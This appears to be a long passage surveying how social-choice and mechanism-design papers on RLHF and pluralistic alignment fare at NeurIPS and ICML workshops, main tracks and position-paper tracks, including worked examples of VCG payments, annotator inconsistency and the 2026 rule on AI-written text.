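These cases don't show that a game-theoretic paper must propose a training algorithm to be accepted. NeurIPS accepted the distortion paper, whose main contribution is an analysis of existing methods. *Jackpot!* trained a language model and still had no known venue 17 months later, though it may not have been submitted anywhere. Its central theorem takes a few lines of algebra and connects two known ideas, while Gölz and colleagues proved new upper and lower bounds in the distortion paper. This difference could explain the outcomes, but so could chance.

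Reviews would be better evidence, but Munos and colleagues' paper was published before ICML began releasing them. In their acknowledgements, they thank the anonymous reviewers for improving the final version but don't describe the changes. The distortion paper's reviews should be public and could show whether anyone asked for more experiments.

The clearer difference is how other researchers could use the work. Halpern and colleagues list several later training methods that search for an equilibrium in a similar way. The two analyses also relied on NLHF, because a welfare bound or a link to a voting rule matters more to a machine learning audience when it applies to a method someone might use. The analyses also gave NLHF a better justification than it had at ICML, where the case for the equilibrium rested largely on small examples.

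Papers that propose an algorithm also face objections that analytical papers can avoid. A reviewer of the ICML paper could fairly have asked for human judges, larger models or a more closely matched RLHF baseline. Those requests would not make sense for the lower bound on distortion, which covers every method that learns from one comparison per annotator.

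## Workshops, and one paper's route to the main conference

A workshop is a meeting of a day or two on a narrow subject, usually attached to a larger conference. Researchers propose the subject, and if the conference gives them a slot, they issue their own call for papers and recruit reviewers. Workshop papers usually don't count as formal publications, so their authors can still submit them to a conference's main track.

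*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first appeared online in May 2024, then at a NeurIPS workshop that year and in the NeurIPS main track in 2025. The published version includes experiments, while the early version contained only theory.

### How workshops choose papers

NeurIPS accepted 56 workshops in 2024. Its organisers wrote that they couldn't accept all of the many strong proposals about large language models, and that they had tried to balance mainstream and emerging topics. A proposal for an alignment workshop therefore has to compete with many others. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published figures for 2026, so it's unclear whether slots have become harder to get.

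Each workshop sets its own reviewing rules. SoLaR, the workshop series on socially responsible language modelling where Siththaranjan and colleagues presented their work in 2023, offered at least two reviews per paper in 2024, according to its *Call for Papers*. The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop (2026) at ICML promised at least three, the number a NeurIPS main-track paper normally gets. Both used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names.

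The bigger difference from the main track is that both workshops welcomed unfinished work, position papers and policy papers. A theorist could submit a model with one theorem and no applications, or an argument with no theorem.

Workshop reviewers may also be different. Because of the volume of submissions, the 2026 Pluralistic Alignment workshop required every paper to have at least one author willing to review for the workshop. Someone who works on disagreement between annotators is therefore more likely to review a paper on voting axioms there than in the main track, where reviewers cover all of machine learning. That reviewer probably needs less persuading that the subject matters, but won't necessarily check a proof more carefully.

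Main-track papers are archival, meaning they count as formal publications and their authors can't submit them again elsewhere. Both workshops were non-archival and put accepted papers only on their websites. SoLaR excluded scientific papers that had already appeared at an archival venue. It accepted either the NeurIPS 2024 or the ICLR 2025 template, so someone preparing a paper for ICLR could send SoLaR the same manuscript without reformatting it.

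Authors can also present one paper at several workshops. The website for *PAL* (2024), a method for learning from people with different preferences, lists five NeurIPS workshops and two ICML workshops, all in 2024. Counting workshop papers would therefore exaggerate the amount of research on a subject. Workshop acceptance is also weaker evidence of approval than main-track acceptance, since workshops accept unfinished work and seldom publish how many papers they reject.

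### When exaggerating a preference pays

Sun and colleagues consider a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups of customers. Each group has a reward model that gives every possible response a nonnegative score, and the scores add up to 1. Members value a language model by the average score of its responses. Only the group knows its true size and scores, so it can misreport either.

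The company announces a training rule and a payment rule, collects the reports and trains the model. The paper concentrates on training rules that maximise total value, less a penalty for changing the original model:

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n − λD

Here v_i is the value to each member of group i, D measures how far the model has moved and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If D is the KL divergence, the trained model's probability for each response is proportional to

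original probability × e^(R/λ)

where R is the total reported score for the response, weighted by group size.

Suppose two groups have one member each, and the original model gives detailed answers half the time and brief answers the other half. The first group scores detailed answers at 0.75 and brief ones at 0.25, and the second reverses those scores. With λ at 0.25, truthful reports cancel out, so the model doesn't change and each group gets a value of 0.5. If the first group claims to care only about detail by reporting scores of 1 and 0, the share of detailed answers rises to 88%. The first group's value then rises to 0.69, and the second's falls to 0.31.

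The second group can exaggerate too, which brings the split back to 50–50. But then the company can't tell two groups with mild preferences from two with extreme ones.

The early version includes a theorem that goes further. It shows that under a wide range of training rules without payments, truthful reporting is strongly dominated, meaning that some other report gives the group a higher value whatever the other groups do. The only exception is a group that values some responses equally and the rest at zero.

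As stated, that theorem is false. Suppose the original model gives response A 1% of the time, B 2% and C 97%, and λ is 1. A group scores them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The best lie for this group depends on what the other group reports:

| The group's report | Its value if the other group wants only A | Its value if the other group wants only B |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.0397 | 0.0406 |
| Full score for A | 0.0492 | 0.0362 |
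| Full score for B | 0.0362 | 0.0577 |

In both cases, one of the lies beats the truth. But exaggerating in the wrong direction does worse than telling the truth, because it gives up influence over a response that the other group is making more common. No intermediate report beats the truth in both columns. The example satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, so truthful reporting isn't strongly dominated, even though it isn't the best choice in either case.

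The error doesn't undermine the case for charging customers, which requires only that they sometimes benefit from lying, but it limits how strongly the authors can state the problem. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they make the weaker claim that truthful reporting is "sub-optimal" under most circumstances.

### Charging each group for its effect on the others

The proposed payment is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed between 1961 and 1973. Each group pays for the loss that its participation causes the others. The company calculates the payment for each group as follows:

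1. Train a model for all the other groups, leaving this one out.
2. Add up the value of that model to the other groups and subtract the penalty for changing the original.
3. Do the same for the model trained for everyone.
4. Charge the group the difference.

In the first example, leaving out the first group produces a model that gives brief answers 88% of the time. It is worth 0.61 to the second group after the penalty, compared with 0.50 for the compromise model, so the first group pays 0.11. Exaggerating would raise that payment to 0.38:

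| The first group's report | Value to the first group | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Exaggerated | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

This works because a group's value minus its payment equals the total value to all groups, after the penalty, minus an amount that the group's own report can't affect. Each group therefore wants the company to maximise the true total, which the company can do only if the group reports truthfully. Mechanism designers call this property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, meaning that truth-telling is a best choice whatever the others report. The property applies to reported group sizes as well as scores.

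The payments also never exceed the value that a truthful group gets from the model. Such a group does at least as well by taking part as by staying out and using the model trained for the others. In the example, that model would be worth 0.31 to the first group, which gets 0.39 by taking part.

However, the payments may not cover the cost of training. If both groups had the first group's preferences, each would pay only about 0.02, because neither would impose much on the other. The company could lose money on customers who want the same thing. It can add a fixed charge that doesn't depend on the group's report, and Sun and colleagues derive the highest charge that keeps truthful groups willing to take part.

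Under a continuity condition, they also prove that any other truthful payment rule for this kind of training differs from theirs only by such a charge. When group sizes are public, this follows from a known theorem, because a group's possible preferences form a connected set. When group sizes are private, they need a new proof, because a group can have one member or two but not one and a half, which splits the set into separate pieces. The new proof requires that small changes in the total reported scores cause only small changes in the trained model. They show that this holds for two common penalties, including KL divergence.

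This uniqueness result is one of the paper's clearer contributions. The payment rule was already established, as was the general test, from 1987, for whether any payments can make a training rule truthful. A reviewer who knew this literature could reasonably have asked how much of the paper was new to mechanism design. For a machine learning reviewer, the whole approach might be new, and the harder question would be whether anyone could use it.

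The main obstacle is the extra training needed to work out the payments, which takes ten additional runs for ten groups. The early version suggests two shortcuts. One is to choose from models saved during the main run, but each group's report influences those models, so truth-telling may no longer be the best choice. The other is to stop the extra runs early. Truth-telling then remains the best choice, but a poorly trained comparison model lowers the payments, possibly below zero, so the company could have to pay its customers.

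Real training is also never exact. If the scores the company uses differ from the reported scores by at most ε, a group that reports its size truthfully can gain at most 2ε per member by lying about its scores. With errors of up to 0.01, the gain is at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The early version doesn't test whether fine-tuning is that accurate.

The mechanism is better suited to customers who share a model than to ordinary RLHF. Annotators are usually paid for their opinions, and a company that charged them in proportion to their influence would probably recruit few of them. Payments are possible in principle, but many people whose preferences should affect a public model never deal with the company.

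### What changed between the workshop and the main track

The 2024 NeurIPS listing for *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, by Sun and colleagues, doesn't name a workshop. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, places the paper in that year's Pluralistic Alignment workshop. The abstract on the NeurIPS listing is almost the same as the early preprint's, while ML Anthology has one that the authors had substantially rewritten.

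The version that Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) published in the main track has the same title and a sixth author. Its abstract keeps much of the rewritten text and adds further results:

| | Early preprint, 2024 | Workshop abstract in the index, 2024 | Main-track abstract, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Earlier research ignores people's reasons to misreport | A provider sells fine-tuning to customers who may misreport | The same, adding that misreporting could harm the result |
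| Truth-telling without payments | Strictly dominated under a wide range of training rules | Sub-optimal under most circumstances | The same, but only for rules that maximise total value |
| Conditions on payments | Sufficient conditions for uniqueness | The same | Also necessary conditions for truthfulness and "other principles" |
| Imperfect inputs | Approximately truthful | Not mentioned | Approximately truthful |
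| Experiments | None | Not mentioned | Uses results from training real language models |

Readers of the early version could reasonably ask why anyone would pay to influence a language model. In the new framing, the people paying are customers buying a service, so payments are normal. Sun and colleagues had described a fine-tuning provider from the start, but the early abstract opens with the gap in previous research and mentions the provider only later.

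A search found no public reviews of the paper from either year, so no change can be tied to a particular reviewer. The new framing and the weaker claim about truth-telling are both in the workshop abstract, so unless the authors edited the abstract later, the 2025 main-track reviewers can't have prompted either change. The workshop's reviewers might have prompted them, or the authors might have noticed the problems themselves.

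The experiments and the necessary conditions first appear in the 2025 abstract. The authors may have added them before submitting to the main track, in response to reviews, or after acceptance. Since NeurIPS doesn't accept revised papers during review, any results that mattered to the decision were probably in the submission or the authors' reply. Another conference may also have rejected the paper earlier, or NeurIPS itself may have rejected it in 2024 without making the reviews public.

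The experiments could have helped the paper without being necessary. Theorems can prove that truth-telling is the best choice when the company trains the ideal model, but researchers need experiments to measure how close real training comes to that ideal. However, Ge and colleagues won a spotlight in 2024 without any experiments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues already had experiments at the workshop stage. These examples don't suggest that theorists use workshops mainly to find out which experiments to add.

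### Workshops that took this kind of work

In December 2023, researchers met in Berkeley to discuss social choice for AI ethics and safety. The meeting led to a position paper on using social choice in alignment, which Sun and colleagues cite. Similar meetings followed at conferences on general AI and on multi-agent systems. Heitzig's *Save the date 19+20 October* (2024) announced a two-day workshop at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Santiago de Compostela. He signed it with two co-organisers, "Wes" and "Vince", evidently Wesley Holliday and Vincent Conitzer, his co-authors on the position paper.

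The next workshop took place in Detroit in May 2025, at AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. In *Call for submissions for SC4AI'25*, Holliday (2024) invited full papers or extended abstracts on topics including traditional or computational social choice that "might be relevant in the AI context". A theorem about voting therefore needed only a possible connection to AI, a much weaker requirement than Noothigattu and colleagues faced at NeurIPS in 2020, when a reviewer doubted that their voting axioms were of interest to the conference. The call also covered reinforcement learning from the feedback of many people, so papers about training methods were eligible too.

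Dai and Fleisig presented *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* in 2024 at R2-FM, an ICLR workshop on the broader subject of reliable and responsible foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many uses. They compare voting with RLHF, redefine standard requirements from social choice theory to suit RLHF, and suggest using them to analyse open problems. They end by placing social choice within political theory on democracy and collective decisions.

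The redefinitions are needed because axioms often assume something that RLHF lacks. In a typical election, for example, every voter can rank every candidate, but annotators see only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so an axiom about complete rankings doesn't directly apply. Ge and colleagues handled part of the problem a few months later with linear social choice. Their theorems were easier to judge as a research contribution than a conceptual map of the subject, which may help explain why their paper had a spotlight in the main track and the other a place in a workshop.

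NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* was more specialised. Its nine organisers in 2024 included Maarten Sap, Amy Zhang and He He. The workshop accepted both the mechanism design paper and *PAL*, which learns a reward model that allows for differences between people. Sun and colleagues ask how to make people report their preferences honestly, while methods like *PAL* generally assume that they do. Theorists could therefore meet researchers whose methods depend on honest reports.

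The organisers of ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, held in 2026, explicitly linked alignment to collective decisions, writing that they wanted to draw on existing ways of governing and building consensus to deal with conflicts between people's values. None of the workshops described here seems to have published an acceptance rate.

ICML's 2026 site also lists *EGGROLL-IPO*, a workshop paper on maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind Nash learning from human feedback. The listing doesn't name the workshop, though the paper's subtitle begins with "Pluralistic Alignment". Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues object that AI companies write the principles that determine what their own models should value. They argue that standard RLHF makes it hard to do otherwise, because the computers that train a model must constantly exchange large amounts of data. This rules out a system in which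 many people contribute their own computers and preferences.

Their alternative uses evolution strategies, a training method that tries many small random changes to a model and moves it towards the changes that score well. Each participant only has to return a single number rating a change. If that number is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, averaging over participants gives the Borda count, which has the problems already described. Lamerton and colleagues instead calculate the number with a formula from online IPO, an existing training method. They argue that this leads to the maximal lottery.

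They report that this beat the simple score in three controlled experiments, which tested preferences that form a cycle, the effect of adding or removing an option, and whether training converges when the model produces whole sequences of text. Both methods used the same optimiser, so the comparison isolates the effect of the scoring formula. It doesn't show that evolution strategies are better than ordinary RLHF, or that the system would work with thousands of real participants.

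Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero, a co-author of *EGGROLL-IPO*, also led *Jackpot!*, which used maximal lotteries to analyse existing training methods. *EGGROLL-IPO* uses them to justify a new method. In its abstract, Lamerton and colleagues call the maximal lottery the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies Arrow's axioms. That uniqueness depends on assumptions about how people compare lotteries, which the abstract leaves out. A reviewer who knows social choice theory would probably ask for those assumptions in a main-track version.

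## Position-paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS

A position paper argues for a view about what people should do, and reviewers judge the argument rather than any new results. Alignment workshops welcome such papers but don't usually publish them formally. ICML and NeurIPS publish them in separate position-paper tracks; ICML had one in 2024, and NeurIPS started its own in 2025. Neither track requires experiments, which removes one obstacle for theorists, but both conferences direct papers whose main contribution is a technical result to the main track.

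### The case for social choice

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, ICML 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. Its twelve authors include philosophers, a mathematician and AI researchers, and they drew on discussions at the Berkeley meeting of December 2023. They expect this approach to make AI systems fairer, more accurate on matters of fact, and more widely accepted by the people they affect. The main text has no new theorems or experiments.

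Their argument depends on the fact that well-known voting rules can disagree. In their example, 23 people rank three options:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three rules produce three different winners:

- Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
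- The majority preferences form a cycle, so the ranked pairs rule drops the narrowest one, A over B, which leaves B first.

Under ideal conditions, a developer who fits a single reward model to these people's comparisons gets the Borda result, even though no one chose that rule.

Conitzer and colleagues think social choice theory can help with several earlier decisions too:

- What should people choose between? Nobody can compare the parameters of two neural networks, but people can compare responses to a prompt. A rule could then select one response, several, or a probability for each.
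- Who should give feedback? Developers have often recruited annotators through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They could instead select people as organisers select citizens' assemblies, or let those affected elect representatives.
- What form should the feedback take? It should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Written comments met only the first two conditions with the methods of 2024. Sorting responses alphabetically meets the first and third but reveals nothing about values.
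- Should there be one AI system or several? Groups that disagree strongly could each have their own, but systems with different goals might come into conflict.

Their main proposal is reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF). In the simpler version, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the collective ranking. The second version combines predicted ratings:

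reward(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

Here ψ is a model that predicts how a person with features f would rate response y to prompt x. The developer generates N sets of features that represent the affected population, and W combines the predicted ratings into one reward. If ψ ignores the features, it becomes an ordinary reward model.

In a third proposal, simulated people vote on the responses, and the language model learns to imitate the winning responses without using a reward. The vote could also take place each time someone uses the system, with no fine-tuning. A voting rule that picks several winners could give the user a list of typical answers.

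Conitzer and colleagues tested none of these designs. The simpler version needs several rankings per prompt instead of one. The others rely on predicting a person's opinions from their features, so a model that predicts a minority's opinions badly would cast the wrong votes on that minority's behalf. RLCHF also faces the problem Ge and colleagues identified, that a reward model with limited flexibility may be unable to reproduce a collective ranking.

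The paper also discusses which properties of voting rules matter most for chatbots. One is independence of clones, which means that adding a near-identical option shouldn't change which of the other options wins. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, and the group uses plurality voting, which counts only first places. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26% of the first places and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. The Borda count has the same weakness. Near-identical options are far more common among chatbot responses, which can paraphrase one another, than among restaurants.

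Another is resistance to strategic voting. Suppose a rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, while a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to the 3 the rater wants. The median is 6 in both cases, so the rater gains nothing by lying. Using the median avoids the payments that Sun and colleagues propose, but it guarantees honesty only if each rater wants the result to be as close as possible to their honest rating.

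Conitzer and colleagues don't recommend a particular voting rule, and they leave open whether everyone's feedback should count equally, since some evaluators have more experience. They also ask what to do if people lack settled preferences. Correcting their feedback assumes that they have "true" values to recover, and a developer could misuse such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

### Why the authors wrote it and how the title changed

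Nathan Lambert, an RLHF researcher and co-author of the paper, explained its origins in *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, an April 2024 post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He had gone to the Berkeley meeting mainly to talk to some of the other participants, and had not known that whole subfields of economics studied the problems he was working on. He wrote that the group had produced a "white paper" to encourage wider engagement with alignment, and admitted that he was still learning the material.

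Lambert's interest was also practical. Companies that claim to learn a model of human preferences give auditors reason to ask how they do it, and he thought social choice theory would force developers to be explicit about their decisions. His account suggests that the paper was meant to introduce two groups of researchers to each other, which may explain why it covers so many questions and settles few of them.

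In April, the paper had a title that described its subject, *Social Choice for AI Alignment: Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. By June, the title had changed to a recommendation, and the ICML proceedings added "Position:" to the front. ICML's 2026 rules require a title that states the position, and a similar rule in 2024 would explain the change. Lambert's post already describes combining several people's rankings, adding annotators' features to the reward model and simulating a group of labellers, so the April version contained the main proposals. The reviews are not public, so it is unclear whether reviewers asked for any changes.

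Lambert later included the paper in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, part of the RLHF Book's lecture notes. He introduces it after Arrow's theorem and the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that people have preferences about their own preferences. Lambert adds that preferences may therefore be impossible to measure.

Another 2024 ICML position paper, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen and colleagues, focused on how a model should serve diverse users. In a summary quoted by Interconnects, co-author Nouha Dziri explains that an "Overton pluralistic" model combines the range of reasonable answers into one response, while a "steerably pluralistic" model can adopt a particular set of values. The paper also proposes benchmarks, including one that scores a model against an explicitly modelled jury. Lambert considered this approach more technical and easier to pursue within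 existing RLHF research. Researchers can build and measure the properties it describes, but someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable and who sits on the jury.

### Whether annotators have preferences to combine

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) disputes two assumptions of RLHF, that annotators have settled preferences and that the task records them. Research on pluralistic alignment mostly disputes a third assumption, that combining annotators' answers recovers what people want. The paper argues that researchers should test the first two before debating how to combine answers.

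Their case comes partly from survey research. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people often gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted them into four types:

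| Type of answer | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude, with no preference behind it | A routine reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Preference constructed on the spot | A neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?", rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
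| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement that an insurrection's leader can't be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

The examples are striking, but the categories depend partly on how the researchers judge the content. They define a non-attitude as an inconsistent answer about something that gives no basis for a preference, so their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes adds little.

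They also used PluriHarms, in which annotators rate how harmful prompts are. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the 281 paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request sounds more like ordinary engineering, though suppressing automatic shutdown is still dangerous.

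The broader estimates of inconsistency are less reliable. The researchers report differences of at least 15 points in 35.7% of the PluriHarms comparisons, but these include four pairs in which they thought one prompt should score higher. In PRISM, the rate was 19.9% across all 683 comparisons of similar exchanges but 56.4% for the median annotator. Both figures can be right if many annotators contributed only a few comparisons, too few to measure any one person's consistency well.

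Their most consequential result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators would reduce the influence of people who tend to give lower harm ratings. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

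Filtering out the less consistent annotators also affects whose judgements count. These annotators were more permissive, so excluding them would make the combined judgements stricter. Conitzer and colleagues had warned about this kind of correction two years earlier.

The experiments also don't directly test the comparisons that most of the voting theorems use. Someone might rate a response 60 one day and 80 the next, yet prefer it to the alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two responses is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question, and that many people have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The preprint *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) offers separate evidence about comparisons from a human experiment, in which participants failed to notice 91% of secret swaps of their preferences. Failing to notice a swap makes a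 strong and stable preference less likely, though the person may still have had a preference.

If many answers are arbitrary, the theorems remain true but some axioms become less attractive. Five annotators who choose at random between two responses will all pick the same one 1 time in 16. A rule that enforces Pareto optimality must treat this accidental agreement as a unanimous preference.

According to its published text, the paper by Ghafouri and colleagues is part of the ICML 2026 proceedings, and a third-party index lists it as a spotlight. ICML's site has what is evidently an earlier version, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. Its abstract says only that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination", while the published abstract says annotators' responses often don't reflect such preferences. The earlier abstract also doesn't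 mention the two datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues may have added the experiments later or just given them more prominence, even though the track didn't require any.

### How the tracks judge papers

ICML and NeurIPS used similar criteria at first, but NeurIPS changed its emphasis for 2026:

| | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2025 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | A compelling position that deserves more exposure | The same | A novel and rigorous contribution to a current debate |
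| Discussion of opposing views | Required | Included if appropriate | Encouraged |
| Practical steps | A review criterion | Not a separate criterion | Not a separate criterion |
| Technical papers | Discouraged if persuasion is a minor element | Sent to the main track if they don't argue for a position | May be rejected if they clearly fit another track |

Reviewers at ICML in 2026 and NeurIPS in 2025 didn't have to agree with a position to recommend it. ICML also requires a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". A general claim that alignment should respect human diversity would probably fail this test, because few people would dispute it. A claim that developers should stop using the Borda count would have a better chance.

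The 2026 NeurIPS rules allow authors to support a position with reasoning, experiments or an analysis of earlier research. NeurIPS also explicitly welcomes methods from other disciplines, which should suit social choice theorists. But literature reviews are not eligible, so a survey of voting axioms would need an argument about how to use them.

### Acceptance figures and complaints about technical bias

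The acceptance rate is known for only one year of these tracks. A search found no submission or acceptance figures for ICML's position track in any year, and no acceptance figures for NeurIPS 2026, although the organisers had planned to announce decisions on 24 September.

Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) reported in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* that the track received 657 submissions and that they had rejected 140 before review, though they later let a few of those through after further debate. In October, NeurIPS (2025) announced that reviewers had considered 496 papers and the conference had accepted 40. That is about 8% of the papers considered and about 6% of all submissions, compared with 24.52% for the main track.

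The organisers chose to accept few papers so that they could publicise each one more. The low acceptance rate therefore doesn't mean that the submissions were worse than those in the main track, and even papers with high scores had a good chance of being rejected.

Engelhardt and Gorman, who chaired the track, also described submissions they called "semi-technical", in which researchers argued that the community should adopt their own method for many problems and offered benchmark results as evidence. The chairs rejected these papers without review because technical reviewers were better placed to assess them. In October, the organisers added that some technically strong papers had been a poor fit because they needed specialist knowledge, which might limit discussion.

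This second reason could exclude a theory paper even if it doesn't promote a method. For example, a paper that uses a difficult proof to argue against the Borda count takes a clear position, but few people at a machine learning conference could discuss the proof.

When NeurIPS (2026) announced changes to its position-paper track, the organisers acknowledged that many people had perceived a bias against technical topics. They attributed part of this perception to papers that belonged in the main track, but accepted that the reviewers' expertise might have been too narrow. They didn't publish acceptance rates by topic, so the size of any bias is unknown.

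For 2026, the organisers recruited reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks and invited papers on specialised subjects, giving "Bayesian learning is crucial for LLMs" as one example. They gave more weight to the quality of the argument and less to how much discussion it might start. They also planned to bring acceptance standards closer to those of the other tracks, which could raise the acceptance rate.

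In 2026, authors regained the chance to discuss reviews with their reviewers. In 2025, they could respond only through a survey, which area chairs read before making recommendations, so a theorist couldn't directly correct a reviewer who had misunderstood a proof. About 35% of reviewers were unresponsive that year, and the organisers had to find replacements, which delayed decisions. Under the 2026 rules, reviewers who miss deadlines can have the reviews of their own papers withheld, even if those papers are in another track.

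### The rule on AI-written text

The 2026 track also required authors to write their papers themselves. They could use AI in their research, but in the main text they could use it only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. A theorist could therefore use a language model to find a counterexample, as long as a person wrote the argument around it. The organisers didn't want reviewers to have to work out whether AI-generated text expressed ideas that the authors had checked.

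In June, NeurIPS (2026) described how it had used Pangram, a commercial detector, to enforce the rule. Pangram divides a paper into passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. A paper's score is the percentage of its passages that Pangram flags. At the default passage length of 250 to 350 words, 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%. Only 8.2% of the papers checked from the 2025 position track had scored 100%.

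A long passage can trigger the detector even if AI wrote only part of it, so the organisers switched to passages of about 100 words. This cut the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. They then rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, with no ordinary right of appeal:

| Pangram score | Additional grounds | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several sole-authored submissions or another rejected paper | 79 |
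| At least 50% | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 |

For another 123 papers, with scores between 80% and 90%, they asked authors to provide evidence of their own work by 15 June, such as a version history showing the paper before and after AI edits. The post came out before that deadline, so the final number of rejections could be as high as 301, or 31% of submissions.

The organisers' checks suggest that false accusations were uncommon. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, scored 50% or higher with the default passages. In a separate test, the detector flagged none of the permitted uses, but that test used only ten text samples. The strict threshold missed some violations. Of ten papers generated entirely by ChatGPT, three scored below 90% with the shorter passages.

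These rejections make any eventual acceptance rate for 2026 harder to compare with the 2025 rate. The 2026 rate would be much higher if the organisers counted only the papers that reached reviewers instead of all 969 submissions.

### Whether the tracks help theorists

A theorist can include formal work in a position paper if it supports a recommendation or a broader claim. *Interestingness is an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), a poster on ICML's 2026 list, argues that open-ended AI needs a way to recognise which tasks are likely to lead to further progress. It supports this by defining interestingness formally and analysing it with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. ICML therefore doesn't exclude mathematics from the track, though one paper can't show how often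 reviewers accept such work.

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, which is closer to social choice, shows how an author might turn a formal claim into a position. It claims that combined comparisons can't reveal what separate groups want. For example, if 60% of answers favour A over B, everyone might choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always choose A and the rest always B. More answers of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

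The abstract supports this with simulations of two groups that have opposing preferences. The fitted model's average error was 0.008 on the combined data but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. The paper proposes that researchers disclose who their groups are and how well the model fits each one. ICML's site lists the paper with "Position:" in the title but doesn't show whether it appeared in the position track or at a workshop, so the paper isn't evidence of what the track accepts.

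*Distortion of AI Alignment*, whose main contribution was a set of welfare bounds, appeared in the NeurIPS main track rather than the position-paper track. Gölz and colleagues could have written a position paper recommending Nash learning over RLHF, but they would have had to present the proofs as support for that recommendation. Reviewers might also have found that paper too specialised or better suited to the main track.

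The position tracks are therefore better suited to theorists who want to change what other researchers do than to those with a new theorem to publish. A position paper could argue for Evi Micha's advice to reconsider RLHF algorithms, using the theorems of Ge and colleagues as evidence. The original paper on those theorems would be much harder to fit into the track.

NeurIPS doesn't let authors switch tracks or submit a paper to two at once. In 2026, it also asked authors submitting to the position track to explain in up to 250 words why their paper belonged there. A theorist who can't do this without describing a new theorem should probably submit to the main track, which offered theory as a contribution type that year.

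## The theory category in NeurIPS 2026 reviewing

In 2026, authors submitting to the NeurIPS main track had to label their paper with one of five contribution types. The organisers explained in *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) that good papers develop in many different ways and that they wanted to encourage this diversity. They gave only this general reason and didn't say that reviewers had treated theory unfairly.

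All five types share one review form, but reviewers are supposed to interpret its four criteria (quality, clarity, significance and originality) differently for each. The table condenses the reviewing guidelines that NeurIPS published:

| Type | Main contribution | What reviewers should look for |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anything that doesn't fit the other types, which the organisers expected to be most papers | Well-supported claims and ideas that others are likely to use |
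| Theory | Analysis and proofs | Correct claims, appropriate assumptions, and a new framework or progress on a known problem |
| Use-Inspired | An approach to a specific real-world need | A need that people outside NeurIPS already have, and a design that fits it |
| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea, too broad to validate in one paper | Strong support for the claims and the potential to change the field |
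| Negative Results | An explanation of something that doesn't work or can't be done | A surprising and important result, backed by proofs or careful experiments |

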